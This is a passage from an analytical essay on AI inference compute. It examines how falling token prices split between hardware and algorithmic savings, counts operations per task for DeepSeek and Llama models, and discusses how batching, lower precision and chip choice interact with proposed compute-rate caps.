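Gundlach and colleagues cite an energy study to support their estimate, but hardware plays a larger role in its results than in theirs. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) asked whether personal computers could take over some of data centres' work. They tested more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on chips ranging from Apple's M4 Max to the B200.

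The models answered over a million queries, of which 500,000 were real ChatGPT prompts and 500,000 were reasoning questions. The rest came from two exam-style benchmarks. For the chat prompts, a judge model decided whether each answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The other questions had reference answers. The researchers ran every query ten times, one query at a time, and read the chip's power use every 50 milliseconds. They then calculated two measures of efficiency:

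accuracy per watt = success rate ÷ average power

accuracy per joule = success rate ÷ average energy per query

where energy is power multiplied by time. To follow progress, they paired the best small model of each year with a leading chip for personal computers. The last row below is the power implied by the two rows above it.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
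| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 |
| Implied power | 293 watts | 271 watts | 171 watts |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to hardware. The model factor is just the rise in the success rate (71.3 ÷ 23.2), and the hardware factor is the fall in power (293 ÷ 171). The paper divides the 18-fold rise in accuracy per joule into factors of 3.1 for models and 5.9 for hardware.

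| | Gain over two years | Annual factor | Share of the gain in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, per watt | 3.1 | 1.8 | 68% |
| Hardware, per watt | 1.7 | 1.3 | 32% |
| Models, per joule | 3.1 | 1.8 | 39% |
| Hardware, per joule | 5.9 | 2.4 | 61% |

Hardware looks better per joule than per watt because a watt is a rate of energy use, so accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes. In one of the study's tests on agent tasks, the model MiniMax-M2.5 took 22 seconds per query on an M4 Max drawing 295 watts, and 2 seconds on eight H100s drawing 1,151 watts. The M4 Max had 3.7 times the accuracy per watt, but it used almost three times as much energy per query.

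The per-joule result is closer to the cost of a task, because owners and renters also pay for the time a chip spends on it. It attributes the larger share of the improvement to hardware, but that split is unreliable because the yearly comparison changes the model and the chip together. In the study's tests of identical models, the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times better per joule than the M4 Max, but this compares a data-centre chip with a desktop one and doesn't measure progress over time.

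Some of the 5.9 is probably due to the models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the time saved to faster memory and specialised arithmetic units, but the M4 Max reads memory more slowly than the 2023 chip, at 546 gigabytes per second compared with 672. A chip answering one query at a time spends most of that time reading the model's parameters, so the newer chip should be no faster with the same model. If the per-joule figures describe these pairs, the later model must have saved time by reading less data for each token or by writing shorter answers.

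Hardware specifications support the same conclusion. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* measures operations per second per watt, or equivalently operations per joule. At that rate, efficiency would only double over two years.

Commercial hosts also answer many queries at once. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran 64 queries together on a B200, energy per query fell by a factor of 12 to 20, more than the hardware gain in the two-year comparison.

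The experiment only weakly supports a 3.2-fold annual saving in operations, which would have produced a factor of about 10 over two years rather than 3.1. (A caption in the study gives per-joule gains of 3.0 for models and 5.9 for hardware over only 16 months, which would raise the annual factors to 2.3 and 3.8 but still leave the models' gain below 3.2.) In their conclusion, Gundlach and colleagues compare the same study with the 1.7-fold annual fall in price among the weakest models they tracked, which is a much better match.

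The 3.1 figure also measures how many more queries the newer model answered well, not how many fewer operations it needed for the same queries, which is what a cap would restrict. Even a perfect model could have raised the success rate only 4.3-fold from its 2023 level. The gain also depends on the type of question. Between April 2024 and August 2025, the success rate of the best small models rose 2.8-fold on chat prompts and 1.7-fold on reasoning questions.

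### How far the remainder moves

The effect of the hardware measure is clearest when Gundlach and colleagues' price declines for open-weight models (factors of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME) are divided by different values of h. The last row multiplies the 49% trend by the extra gain in Epoch AI's index of agent capacity.

| Hardware measure | h | Hardware's share of the GPQA decline | Remainder on GPQA | 90% interval | Remainder on AIME |
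|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older trend, leading chips | 1.30 | 16% | 3.5 | 1.7 to 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Newer trend, chips bought | 1.49 | 24% | 3.1 | 1.5 to 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Chips bought in 2025 compared with 2024 | 1.91 | 39% | 2.4 | 1.1 to 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Newer trend, adjusted for memory and communication | 2.64 | 58% | 1.7 | 0.8 to 3.7 | 1.8 |

Replacing the older trend with the newer one changes little. Token prices aren't adjusted for inflation, so the fairest comparison uses the newer trend's rate before adjusting for inflation, 45% a year. This gives a remainder of 3.2 on GPQA Diamond, the same as the published figure.

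The third row is a realistic upper estimate for hosts that used mostly new chips. The fourth is more speculative, because it applies a gain from the year to November 2026 to an earlier period, and capacity for running agents may not affect the cost of answering exam questions in the same way. But if memory and communication mattered as much then as they do in the index, hardware could account for most of the decline on GPQA Diamond. The data would then also be consistent with no saving in operations, because the interval in the fourth row includes 1.

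Even the third row would change a conclusion that depends on the remainder. Replacing 3.2 with 2.4 in Tadepalli's weighted average lowers it from 0.92 to 0.77 a year in logs, below his model's threshold of 0.86 for self-sustaining progress. Using the newer trend's 3.1 gives 0.90, which is still above the threshold.

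## What direct counts of operations show

Removing hardware progress from Gundlach and colleagues' price trend on GPQA Diamond leaves a saving in operations of 1.7-fold to 3.5-fold a year, depending on how hardware progress is measured. Counting operations directly avoids this dependence, and is possible for open-weight models because their developers publish the design. Anyone can work out how many operations a model needs per token and multiply by the tokens it uses on a task. Comparing the result with that of an older model that does the task equally well gives the saving in operations without using prices, markups or chip costs.

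### Operations per token

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are tables of parameters. To process a token, the chip multiplies a list of numbers representing the token by one matrix after another. It multiplies each parameter once and adds the product to a running total. Erdil therefore counts two operations per parameter for each token.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, built largely from blocks called experts. Each expert has three matrices with h × d parameters each, or 3hd in total. The report gives 6hd operations per token for an expert, or two per parameter.

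The rule leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. In the standard design, every layer of the model stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The chip multiplies the new token's own list by each key to get a relevance score, then adds up the values, weighted by those scores. If the lists have w numbers each, one earlier token costs 2w operations for the score and 2w for the sum. For a model with N active parameters and L layers, a token with T tokens before it therefore needs

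operations per token ≈ 2N + 4LwT

Over a whole task with S tokens, read and written, the average token has S ÷ 2 tokens before it, so

operations per task ≈ 2NS + 2LwS²

When a task gets twice as long, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. For a model with 13 billion active parameters, 43 layers and a w of 4,096, each token takes a basic 26 billion operations. Attention adds 3 billion more when the token has 4,000 others before it, and about 700 billion when it has a million.

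The formula leaves out some small calculations, such as choosing which experts to use. It also leaves out larger ones outside the main model, including image processing, safety filters and discarded failed attempts. DeepSeek's newest model has an add-on that predicts the next five tokens for the main model to check. This speeds up generation, but the wrong predictions use operations that the formula doesn't count. Aguirre's definition would include any of these calculations that could have changed the output.

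Published counts of operations often adjust for precision. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations as its predecessor, V3.2, to produce a token after a million-token context. That figure is in 8-bit equivalents, so an operation on 4-bit numbers counts for less than one on 8-bit numbers. A model could therefore improve on this measure by using lower precision, even if it carried out just as many operations.

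### How developers reduce the count

The simplest way to use fewer operations at inference is to build a smaller model and train it for longer. Meta trained the first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. DeepSeek used 32 trillion for V4-Flash and 45 trillion for its successor, V4.1-Flash, which came out in September 2026.

Developers can also distil a small model from better ones. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. The final model then generated its own answers, and DeepSeek trained it to move its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the relevant specialist.

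#### Using part of the model

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. V4-Flash has 257 experts in each of its 43 layers, and each token passes through seven experts per layer. Each expert has about 25 million parameters, so the experts hold 278 billion of the model's 284 billion parameters, but a token uses 7.6 billion of those. Attention and other parts bring the total used per token to 13 billion.

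A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, would need 22 times as many operations at the same total size. It would probably also be better, so the saving at equal quality is probably less than 22-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the cheapest open-weight mixture-of-experts and dense models at each score on GPQA Diamond, as of November 2025. Mixture-of-experts models were cheaper at most medium and high scores, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest. No dense model scored much above 60%. The researchers suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size, so splitting a small model into experts wouldn't help. The mixture-of-experts models were also newer on average, so better data or training could explain some of their advantage.

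V4.1-Flash also uses fewer parameters for input than for output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which most of the prompt passes through only the first 20 layers. The later layers calculate the keys and values they need for the prompt directly from the output of layer 20. A token of input therefore uses 8 billion parameters and a token of output uses 16 billion, so the formula needs a separate N for each.

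#### Cheaper attention

The V4 models use two kinds of compressed attention, in alternating layers. In one kind, the model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into a single entry, gives each entry a quick score, and applies full attention only to the highest-scoring entries (512 in V4-Flash). In the other, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Every layer also attends to the latest 128 tokens without compression.

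The published settings for V4-Flash are enough to estimate the saving. The last row assumes standard attention with the w of 4,096 used above.

| Billions of operations for one token | After 4,000 tokens | After 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 26 | 26 |
| Scoring entries to choose the best | 0.3 | 86 |
| Attention itself | 2.2 | 23 |
| Total | 29 | 135 |
| Total with standard attention | 29 | 730 |

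The new design needs about a fifth as many operations on very long texts, but no fewer on short ones. Most benchmarks behind the published price trends use short questions, so they would not show this saving. It matters much more for agents, which can accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single job.

Quick scoring takes up most of the remaining work on long texts. V4.1-Flash reduces it by having some layers reuse the choices of earlier layers and others search only a shortlist. Its operations per output token rise by a quarter as context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, though this figure is also adjusted for precision.

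#### Stored prompts

When a provider caches an agent's earlier text, it stores the keys and values, so the model processes only the new text at each step.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and calls the model 50 times, adding 1,000 tokens between calls. Storing the results computed for earlier tokens cuts the number of tokens the model processes over the whole job from 1.7 million to 59,000, a factor of 29. The saving in operations is somewhat smaller because the new tokens still have to attend to the old ones.

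Storage space limits how much providers can keep. The uncompressed entries for recent tokens take up about eight times as much space as the compressed ones, so one of DeepSeek's options for V4 is not to store them. V4-Flash must then reprocess up to 5,504 tokens on each call, and the saving in the example drops from 29-fold to about 5-fold. V4.1-Flash uses an approximation that reprocesses far fewer tokens.

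DeepSeek passes much of the benefit on to customers. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that a million input tokens cost $0.15 outside peak hours, or $0.003 if DeepSeek has already stored them.

#### Shorter reasoning

A model that reasons for half as long needs about half the operations, or less if attention is a large part of the total. DeepSeek trains its V4 models with different penalties for long answers, so users can choose from three levels of reasoning.

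Longer reasoning can also make up for a smaller model. V4-Flash achieves results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks if it generates more reasoning tokens. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion, so V4-Flash needs fewer operations as long as it uses less than 3.8 times as many tokens.

### Old and new models compared

The table compares Llama 3 70B, a dense model that Meta released in April 2024, with V4.1-Flash on a task of reading 4,000 tokens and writing 1,000, with no long reasoning. The operation counts leave out attention, which adds only a few percent for Llama at this length. Llama's price is the 90 cents per million tokens that Fireworks charged for input and output alike.

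| | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, reading | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Active parameters, writing | 70 billion | 16 billion |
| Operations to read 4,000 tokens | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
| Operations to write 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Operations per task | 7.0 × 10¹⁴ | 9.6 × 10¹³ |
| Price per task, off-peak | $0.0045 | $0.0012 |
| Price per 10¹⁸ operations | $6.40 | $12.50 |

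Operations per task fell by a factor of 7.3 in 29 months, or a factor of 2.3 a year. The price fell by a factor of 3.8, which is a factor of 1.7 a year if Fireworks' price hadn't changed since Llama's release. DeepSeek charges double at peak times, so the price drop is only a factor of 1.9 for tasks run then.

V4.1-Flash is also a much better model than Llama 3 70B. A smaller recent model could probably match the older model, so these figures understate how far operation counts and prices have fallen at a fixed level of performance.

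The price of each operation roughly doubled, whereas falling chip costs and thinner margins would have lowered it. One likely reason is the mixture-of-experts design. Different tokens in a batch use different experts, so the chips must store and read most of the model's 552 billion parameters while doing arithmetic with only a few billion per token. The design therefore reduces memory use and chip time less than it reduces operations. Chip rents also rose in 2026, and the two companies may have had different markups. Whatever the reason, price trends can understate as well as overstate how quickly a cap on operations would loosen.

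Two of DeepSeek's own models allow a comparison at similar scores. *DeepSeek-V4* reports results on 24 benchmarks, run under the same conditions, for the V3.2 and V4-Flash base models, which have had only the first stage of training. V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of them, including MMLU (88.7 against 87.8), but lower on MATH (57.4 against 60.5) and on one of the two coding tests.

The two models divide text into tokens in almost the same way, so each question comes to about the same number of tokens in both. V3.2 has 37 billion active parameters and V4-Flash has 13 billion, so V3.2 needs about 2.8 times as many operations per question. On the task in the table, switching to V4-Flash would reduce the total from 3.7 × 10¹⁴ operations to 1.3 × 10¹⁴.

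The annual rate of reduction depends on the starting date. V3.2 first appeared in September 2025, nine months before the V4 report, which gives a factor of 4.0 a year. But V3.2 kept the basic design and size of V3, which dates from December 2024. If V3 was already about as good as V3.2, the same reduction took 18 months and the annual factor is 2.0. V3.2 and V4 are both sparse, so comparing them leaves out any gain from switching from dense to sparse models.

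The third comparison is between V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, whose base models roughly match in knowledge, reasoning and coding, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. On the same 5,000-token task, operations fall from 4.9 × 10¹⁴ with V4-Pro to 9.6 × 10¹³ with V4.1-Flash, a factor of 5.1. The two models' reports are only about three months apart, too short a time to calculate a meaningful annual rate.

These are the developer's own tests, but DeepSeek (2026) acted on them by announcing that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and charge the newer model's rates. DeepSeek acknowledges in the report that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge.

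V4.1-Flash took an estimated 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than half of V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴, so extra training computation doesn't explain this saving. Both estimates assume about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek credits the saving to a better design and better data.

An output token needs 3.1 times fewer operations on V4.1-Flash than on V4-Pro, but its price fell by only a factor of 1.5 off-peak and rose at peak times. V4-Pro cost $0.87 per million output tokens in July 2026, and V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak times.

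### The Densing Law

Comparing pairs of models leaves a lot to the choice of pair. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, instead fitted a trend to many open-weight models at once. They asked how many parameters a standard model would need to match each one. A model's "capability density" is

density = parameters the standard model would need ÷ parameters the model has

A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a standard model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

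To find the numerator, the researchers trained six sizes of small model, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the right answer. They then fitted the equation

loss = aN⁻ᵅ + bD⁻ᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. These small models did little better than guessing on the benchmarks themselves, so Xiao and colleagues used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve between loss and score. To evaluate a new model, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the number of parameters a standard model would need if it were trained on a trillion tokens.

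In the preprint, which covers 29 models and five benchmarks, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given score fall by a factor of 10.8 a year. For dense models, operations per token would fall just as quickly.

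One of the preprint's examples compares Mistral-7B, from September 2023, with MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which came out four months later and did at least as well. Both are dense, so operations per token fell in line with parameter count, from about 14 billion to 5 billion.

Xiao and colleagues also tracked the lowest price of any model better than GPT-3.5. It fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, halving about every 2.6 months. If parameter counts halve every 3.3 months, that reduction accounts for 79% of the fall in price on a log scale. This is stronger evidence that fewer operations drive the price decline than Gundlach and colleagues found on either of their benchmarks.

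#### Why the rate may be too high

A factor of 10.8 is more than three times the annual saving that Gundlach and colleagues estimate from prices. Part of the gap may come from following only the densest models, because the record can rise just because there are more models, as with the price frontier. The study comes from the group that develops the MiniCPM models, which were among the record-setters and supplied the training text for the standard model.

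The calculation is also very sensitive at high scores. Working backwards through the equation gives

N = [(loss − bD⁻ᵝ) ÷ a]^(−1/α)

The standard model's loss cannot fall below bD⁻ᵝ at any size, because D is fixed at a trillion tokens. As a new model's loss approaches that limit, the equation gives it an enormous effective size. If α were 0.3, for example, closing a tenth of the remaining gap would raise its effective size by 42%. A model trained on more than a trillion tokens, as most recent ones are, could therefore look extremely dense after a small improvement in its score.

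Contamination would have the same effect. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit it by testing only base models, since later training often includes examples that resemble the tests. They acknowledge that many developers now include such examples in the first stage of training too, and that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks.

Measuring density with base models also leaves out long reasoning. A reasoning model may match a model twice its size by writing ten times as many tokens. The density measure would then show an improvement even though operations per task had risen. The researchers recommend that future versions of the measure compare operations rather than parameters.

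Xiao and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that distillation is the main cause of the saving. They compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from, and only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than the original. They suspect that the others hadn't had enough training. But distillation could still lower the operations needed for a given score, because developers keep producing better models to distil from.

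#### Facts take up space

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) challenges the Densing Law by testing the factual knowledge of 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After allowing for size, accuracy rose with release date by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the Densing Law would predict 1.29. The paper concludes that models have become better at using their parameters for reasoning and language, but not for storing facts.

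Both results could be right, since they come from tests of different abilities. Together they suggest that a cap on operations would become less restrictive quickly for reasoning and more slowly for work that depends on remembering obscure facts.

Even that difference may be smaller than it looks, because storing a fact doesn't require many operations. A mixture-of-experts model can spread its knowledge over hundreds of billions of parameters and use only a few billion for each token. V4.1-Flash also has a separate memory of 196 billion parameters, and it uses the last few tokens to look up entries there with almost no arithmetic. Developers can therefore add knowledge by adding memory, even under a cap on operations.

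DeepSeek's tests also give some reason to think that factual knowledge can be compressed, at least partly. V4-Flash has less than half of V3.2's total parameters, but its base model scored slightly higher on one test of short factual questions (30.1 against 28.3) and clearly higher on another (33.9 against 27.1).

### Fewer tokens for the same score

The number of tokens per task can change even faster than the size of the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that both solved about 27% of FrontierMath problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens on a high reasoning setting, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million on a low one.

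The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of 25 a year. The cost fell by a factor of only about 3, or 5 a year, because each GPT-5.2 token was nearly three times as expensive as one from the earlier model.

The reduction in operations depends on the sizes of the two models, which OpenAI hasn't published. If GPT-5.2 has the same number of active parameters as o4-mini, operations fell at least 8.6-fold. If it has three times as many, operations fell about 3-fold, in line with the cost. If it has nine times as many, operations may not have fallen. A larger model can often reach an answer in fewer steps, so an increase in operations per token probably offset some of the reduction in tokens.

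This comparison also covers only one pair of models at one score. But developers can shorten reasoning in other ways, without a larger model. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

### The rising cost of the best score

In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of achieving the best available score rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as matching earlier scores gets cheaper. For example, if prices fall 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one did.

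If chips became 1.4 times cheaper each year, and markups and utilisation stayed the same, the number of operations used to achieve a record score would have risen by a factor of 4 to 25 a year. These trends are based on only seven record-holders for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks, so the exact rates are unreliable.

Higher spending also accounts for much of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond. Among models on the price-performance frontier, a typical score would rise from 50% to 79% in a year, but only to 66% with the cost of the test held constant. Spending made less difference in mathematics and software engineering. The researchers suggest that those subjects gained more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at practice problems and doesn't directly make each answer more expensive.

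The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning raises costs because it mostly teaches models to make good use of longer answers. Users pay for those longer answers every time, whereas training is a one-off cost. He estimates that developers need 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers.

Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often require long answers and high costs at first, but expects each ability to become about 5 to 10 times cheaper a year. It also considers Ord's estimate shaky because it relies on slopes read from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on one axis. The two positions are compatible, since under a cap on operations a new ability could start out using a large share of the permitted operations, then use less each year as smaller models and shorter reasoning become able to do the same work.

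This catch-up may eventually slow. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can't be good general agents, however well developers distil them, and says that heavily distilled models are more brittle.

### What outsiders can't count

Outsiders often know how many tokens a closed model used, because the provider charges for them. They usually don't know how many active parameters the model has, how its attention works or how much of the prompt was cached. The provider may also run several attempts and show only the best, or send easy questions to a smaller model. Estimating operations from the price would bring back the uncertainty about chips and markups that a direct count avoids.

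*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* offers a partial solution to this problem. If the number of facts a model stores depends on its size, a test of obscure facts can give a rough estimate of a closed model's total parameter count. But the number of operations per token depends on active parameters, and their share of the total varies widely. Mixtral 8x7B uses about one in 4 of its parameters, while V4.1-Flash uses one in 35 when generating text. A closed model with a trillion parameters could therefore need from about 60 billion to 550 billion operations per token, even if the estimate of its total size were exact.

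## Savings that leave the number of operations unchanged

A count of operations shows how much arithmetic a task needs, but not how many chips it occupies or for how long. A host can make tokens much cheaper without reducing the number of operations, either by using its chips more efficiently or by switching to less precise numbers. Whether this lets the host produce more tokens under a cap on compute rate depends on what regulators count.

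### Three ways to count

Under an operations rule, regulators would count the operations that chips carry out each second. Under a capacity rule, they would count the operations the chips could carry out each second at their rated peak, regardless of actual use. Under a precision-weighted rule, they would weight each operation carried out by the number of bits in the numbers involved, so one operation on 16-bit numbers would count as much as two on 8-bit numbers.

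Write R for the cap, F for the operations a task needs, u for utilisation and k for the number of bits. If R is stated in 16-bit operations, the most tasks a system can complete per second is

operations rule: R ÷ F

capacity rule: u × R ÷ F

precision-weighted rule: (16 ÷ k) × R ÷ F

For the capacity rule, suppose regulators rate each chip at its 16-bit speed, as Aguirre does when he equates 10²⁰ FLOP/s with about 100,000 H100s. (An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, so u can then exceed 100%.)

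Aguirre's proposal contains both unweighted rules. The appendix to *Keep the Future Human* defines the inference rate with an operations rule and gives a shortcut, the speed of the whole cluster, which is a capacity rule. For a system at 10% utilisation, the shortcut gives a rate ten times as high as the definition does. The enforcement plan also uses both rules. A cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission to keep running, and its custodian would report the computation it had actually performed.

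US export controls are a precedent for weighting by precision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives each chip a score called total processing performance, the same measure as the bit-operations per second in Epoch AI's price series:

score = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A chip scores 4,800, one of the licensing thresholds, if it performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. An H100 scores about 16,000. The measure is still in use. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, checked in August 2026, exporters of AI chips must state each item's total score on a licence application.

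The export rule applies the weighting to a chip's theoretical peak, regardless of the precision its owner uses, so a cap in the same units would work like the capacity rule. The precision-weighted rule has only the multiplication by bit length in common with the export rule.

Capacity is the easiest of the three to check, because regulators can count chips and read the peak speed from the manufacturer's brochure. Counting the operations carried out requires a meter, and the result depends on what the meter records. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) explains that the H100's generation of chips processes 16-bit matrix rows in blocks of at least 64, even when a batch fills only a few. If eight tokens fill eight of a block's 64 rows, a meter that counted the whole block would record eight times the useful arithmetic. Patil points out that Nvidia's standard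 monitoring tool instead reports the share of time during which any program is running on the chip, which can be high even when the chip is serving a single request.

If the meter counted empty rows, larger batches would make even the operations rule less strict. The rest of this section assumes that regulators count only useful operations.

### Why writing leaves arithmetic units idle

A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every new token. The tokens of a prompt are all known in advance, so the chip can process thousands of them each time it reads the parameters.

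In Erdil's model of inference costs, an H100 reads 3.3 trillion bytes per second and performs up to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 billion bytes at 16-bit precision, so reading it takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip that serves one user therefore spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

Engineers describe this with arithmetic intensity, which *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) defines as the number of operations per byte read from memory. A chip has a "ridge point", its peak operations per second divided by the bytes it can read per second, and work below that intensity is limited by memory. For the H100 the ridge point is about 300. Writing for one user takes two operations for each two-byte parameter, an intensity of 1. With b users in a batch the intensity is b, so

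utilisation ≈ b ÷ 300

until the batch reaches 300. Even chips with much faster memory have this problem. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models several chip designs, finds that arithmetic utilisation is at most 1% at low batch sizes, including on designs that hold the model in fast on-chip memory.

Suppose a host of Llama 3 70B increases its batch size from about 30 to 120 and raises utilisation from 10% to 40%. The table uses H100s at $2 an hour and a cap of 10²⁰.

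| | 10% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 140 billion | 140 billion |
| Chip cost per million tokens | $0.78 | $0.19 |
| Most tokens per second, operations rule | 714 million | 714 million |
| Most tokens per second, precision-weighted rule | 714 million | 714 million |
| Most tokens per second, capacity rule | 71 million | 286 million |
| H100s needed to reach the operations limit | 1 million | 250,000 |

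When only the capacity rule loosens, the cost of a token falls to a quarter of what it was, and so does its price if the host passes on the whole saving.

#### Communication between chips

Large models run on many chips at once, which adds a delay that the simple calculation leaves out. In Erdil's full model,

time per token = communication time + the larger of memory time and arithmetic time

Erdil's efficient set-up for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits uses 13 chips and a batch of 136. The simple formula gives a utilisation of 45%, but his costs imply about 17% of the speed that the chips can sustain, or 11% of their rated peak. Each step takes about 12 milliseconds. Reading the parameters takes about 4 of these, and passing results between chips takes most of the rest. He expects utilisation of 50% or more for prompts, where speed matters less and the chips have more to do at once.

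A host could raise utilisation by running the model more slowly with larger batches. Erdil finds that customers value speed enough to make this unattractive. A cap on capacity might change that, because a host short of permitted chips would have more reason to accept slower responses.

#### Long texts

Batching doesn't help with attention, because each request has its own stored keys and values. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory speed limits attention at any batch size while the model is writing its output. Models run attention in many parallel copies, called heads, and several heads often share one set of keys and values. If g heads share a set at 16-bit precision, the intensity of attention is g operations per byte.

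Mistral Large 2 has a g of 12, so by this formula attention can use at most about 4% of an H100's peak. The model stores 360 kilobytes for every token of context. After 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of stored context for each new token, which alone costs $6.06 per million tokens by Erdil's calculation. With more than seven users in a batch, reading the stored context takes longer than reading the model's weights.

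DeepSeek-V3 reduces memory use by storing a compressed version of the keys and values, at about 60 kilobytes per token, but its attention then needs about four times as much arithmetic. This makes sense for a host whose arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but it makes an operations rule more restrictive. The goals of lower cost per token and fewer operations per token can therefore conflict in a model's design.

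### Five ways to save chip time

#### Lower precision

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less time to read, and recent chips can also multiply them faster. Patil tested three models on H100s with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. At full load, the 8-bit versions produced 31% more tokens per second for the dense Llama 3.1 8B and 69% to 74% more for two mixture-of-experts models. On the older A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point hardware, the 8-bit version of the dense model was slower than the 16-bit version.

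The number of operations stays the same as long as the model's answers remain as good. Under the capacity rule, the cap loosens by the same factor as the speed increases, here 1.3 to 1.7. Under the precision-weighted rule, it loosens by a factor of 2, because each operation counts half as much even if the chips don't run twice as fast.

That factor of 2 requires both numbers in each multiplication to be 8-bit. Hosts often shrink only the parameters and keep the numbers multiplied by them at 16 bits. In Erdil's model, shrinking the parameters this way from 16 to 4 bits lowers the cost of Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens. But the export-control formula uses the bit length of the larger number, so these operations would still count as 16-bit. The saving would loosen the capacity rule and leave the precision-weighted rule unchanged.

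#### Larger batches

Mixtral's 17.5-fold cost range was the smallest that Patil found on the H100. For an 8-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a million tokens cost 36 times as much at one request per second as at full load. On A100s the range was 7-fold to 11-fold, partly because an idle A100 wastes less money. All of these gains would loosen a capacity rule but neither of the other two rules.

These gains come from filling idle machines, though, so a busy host has already made most of them. A system big enough to reach Aguirre's cap probably would have too, since it could run millions of streams of text at once and would rarely lack requests to batch. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) note in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that larger batches also make users wait longer and take up more memory, since every active request needs room for its keys and values.

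#### Separate machines for reading and writing

Reading a prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, while writing the response mostly needs fast memory. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that for Qwen3, writing requires about 100 times as many bytes of data per operation as reading. When one machine does both jobs, a long prompt can delay the next token for other users. Many hosts therefore read prompts on one group of machines, then send the keys and values to another group to write the responses.

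The saving from separating the two jobs depends on how much they interfere with each other, and the 100-fold mismatch between them does not measure it. If prompt reading runs at 30% utilisation on a shared machine and 50% on a separate one, while writing stays at 17%, chip time for a task that reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,000 falls by a factor of 1.4. The operations are the same, and Aguirre's definition would include both groups of machines, because a change in the prompt-reading machines' calculations could change the final answer.

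Separating prompt processing from output generation also lets an operator use different chips for each. Under a capacity rule, an operator would want to generate output on chips with fast memory and low arithmetic speed, since regulators would count arithmetic speed but not memory. A chip with an H100's memory and a quarter of its peak arithmetic speed could generate output almost as fast at small batch sizes while using a quarter as much of the cap.

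#### Speculative decoding

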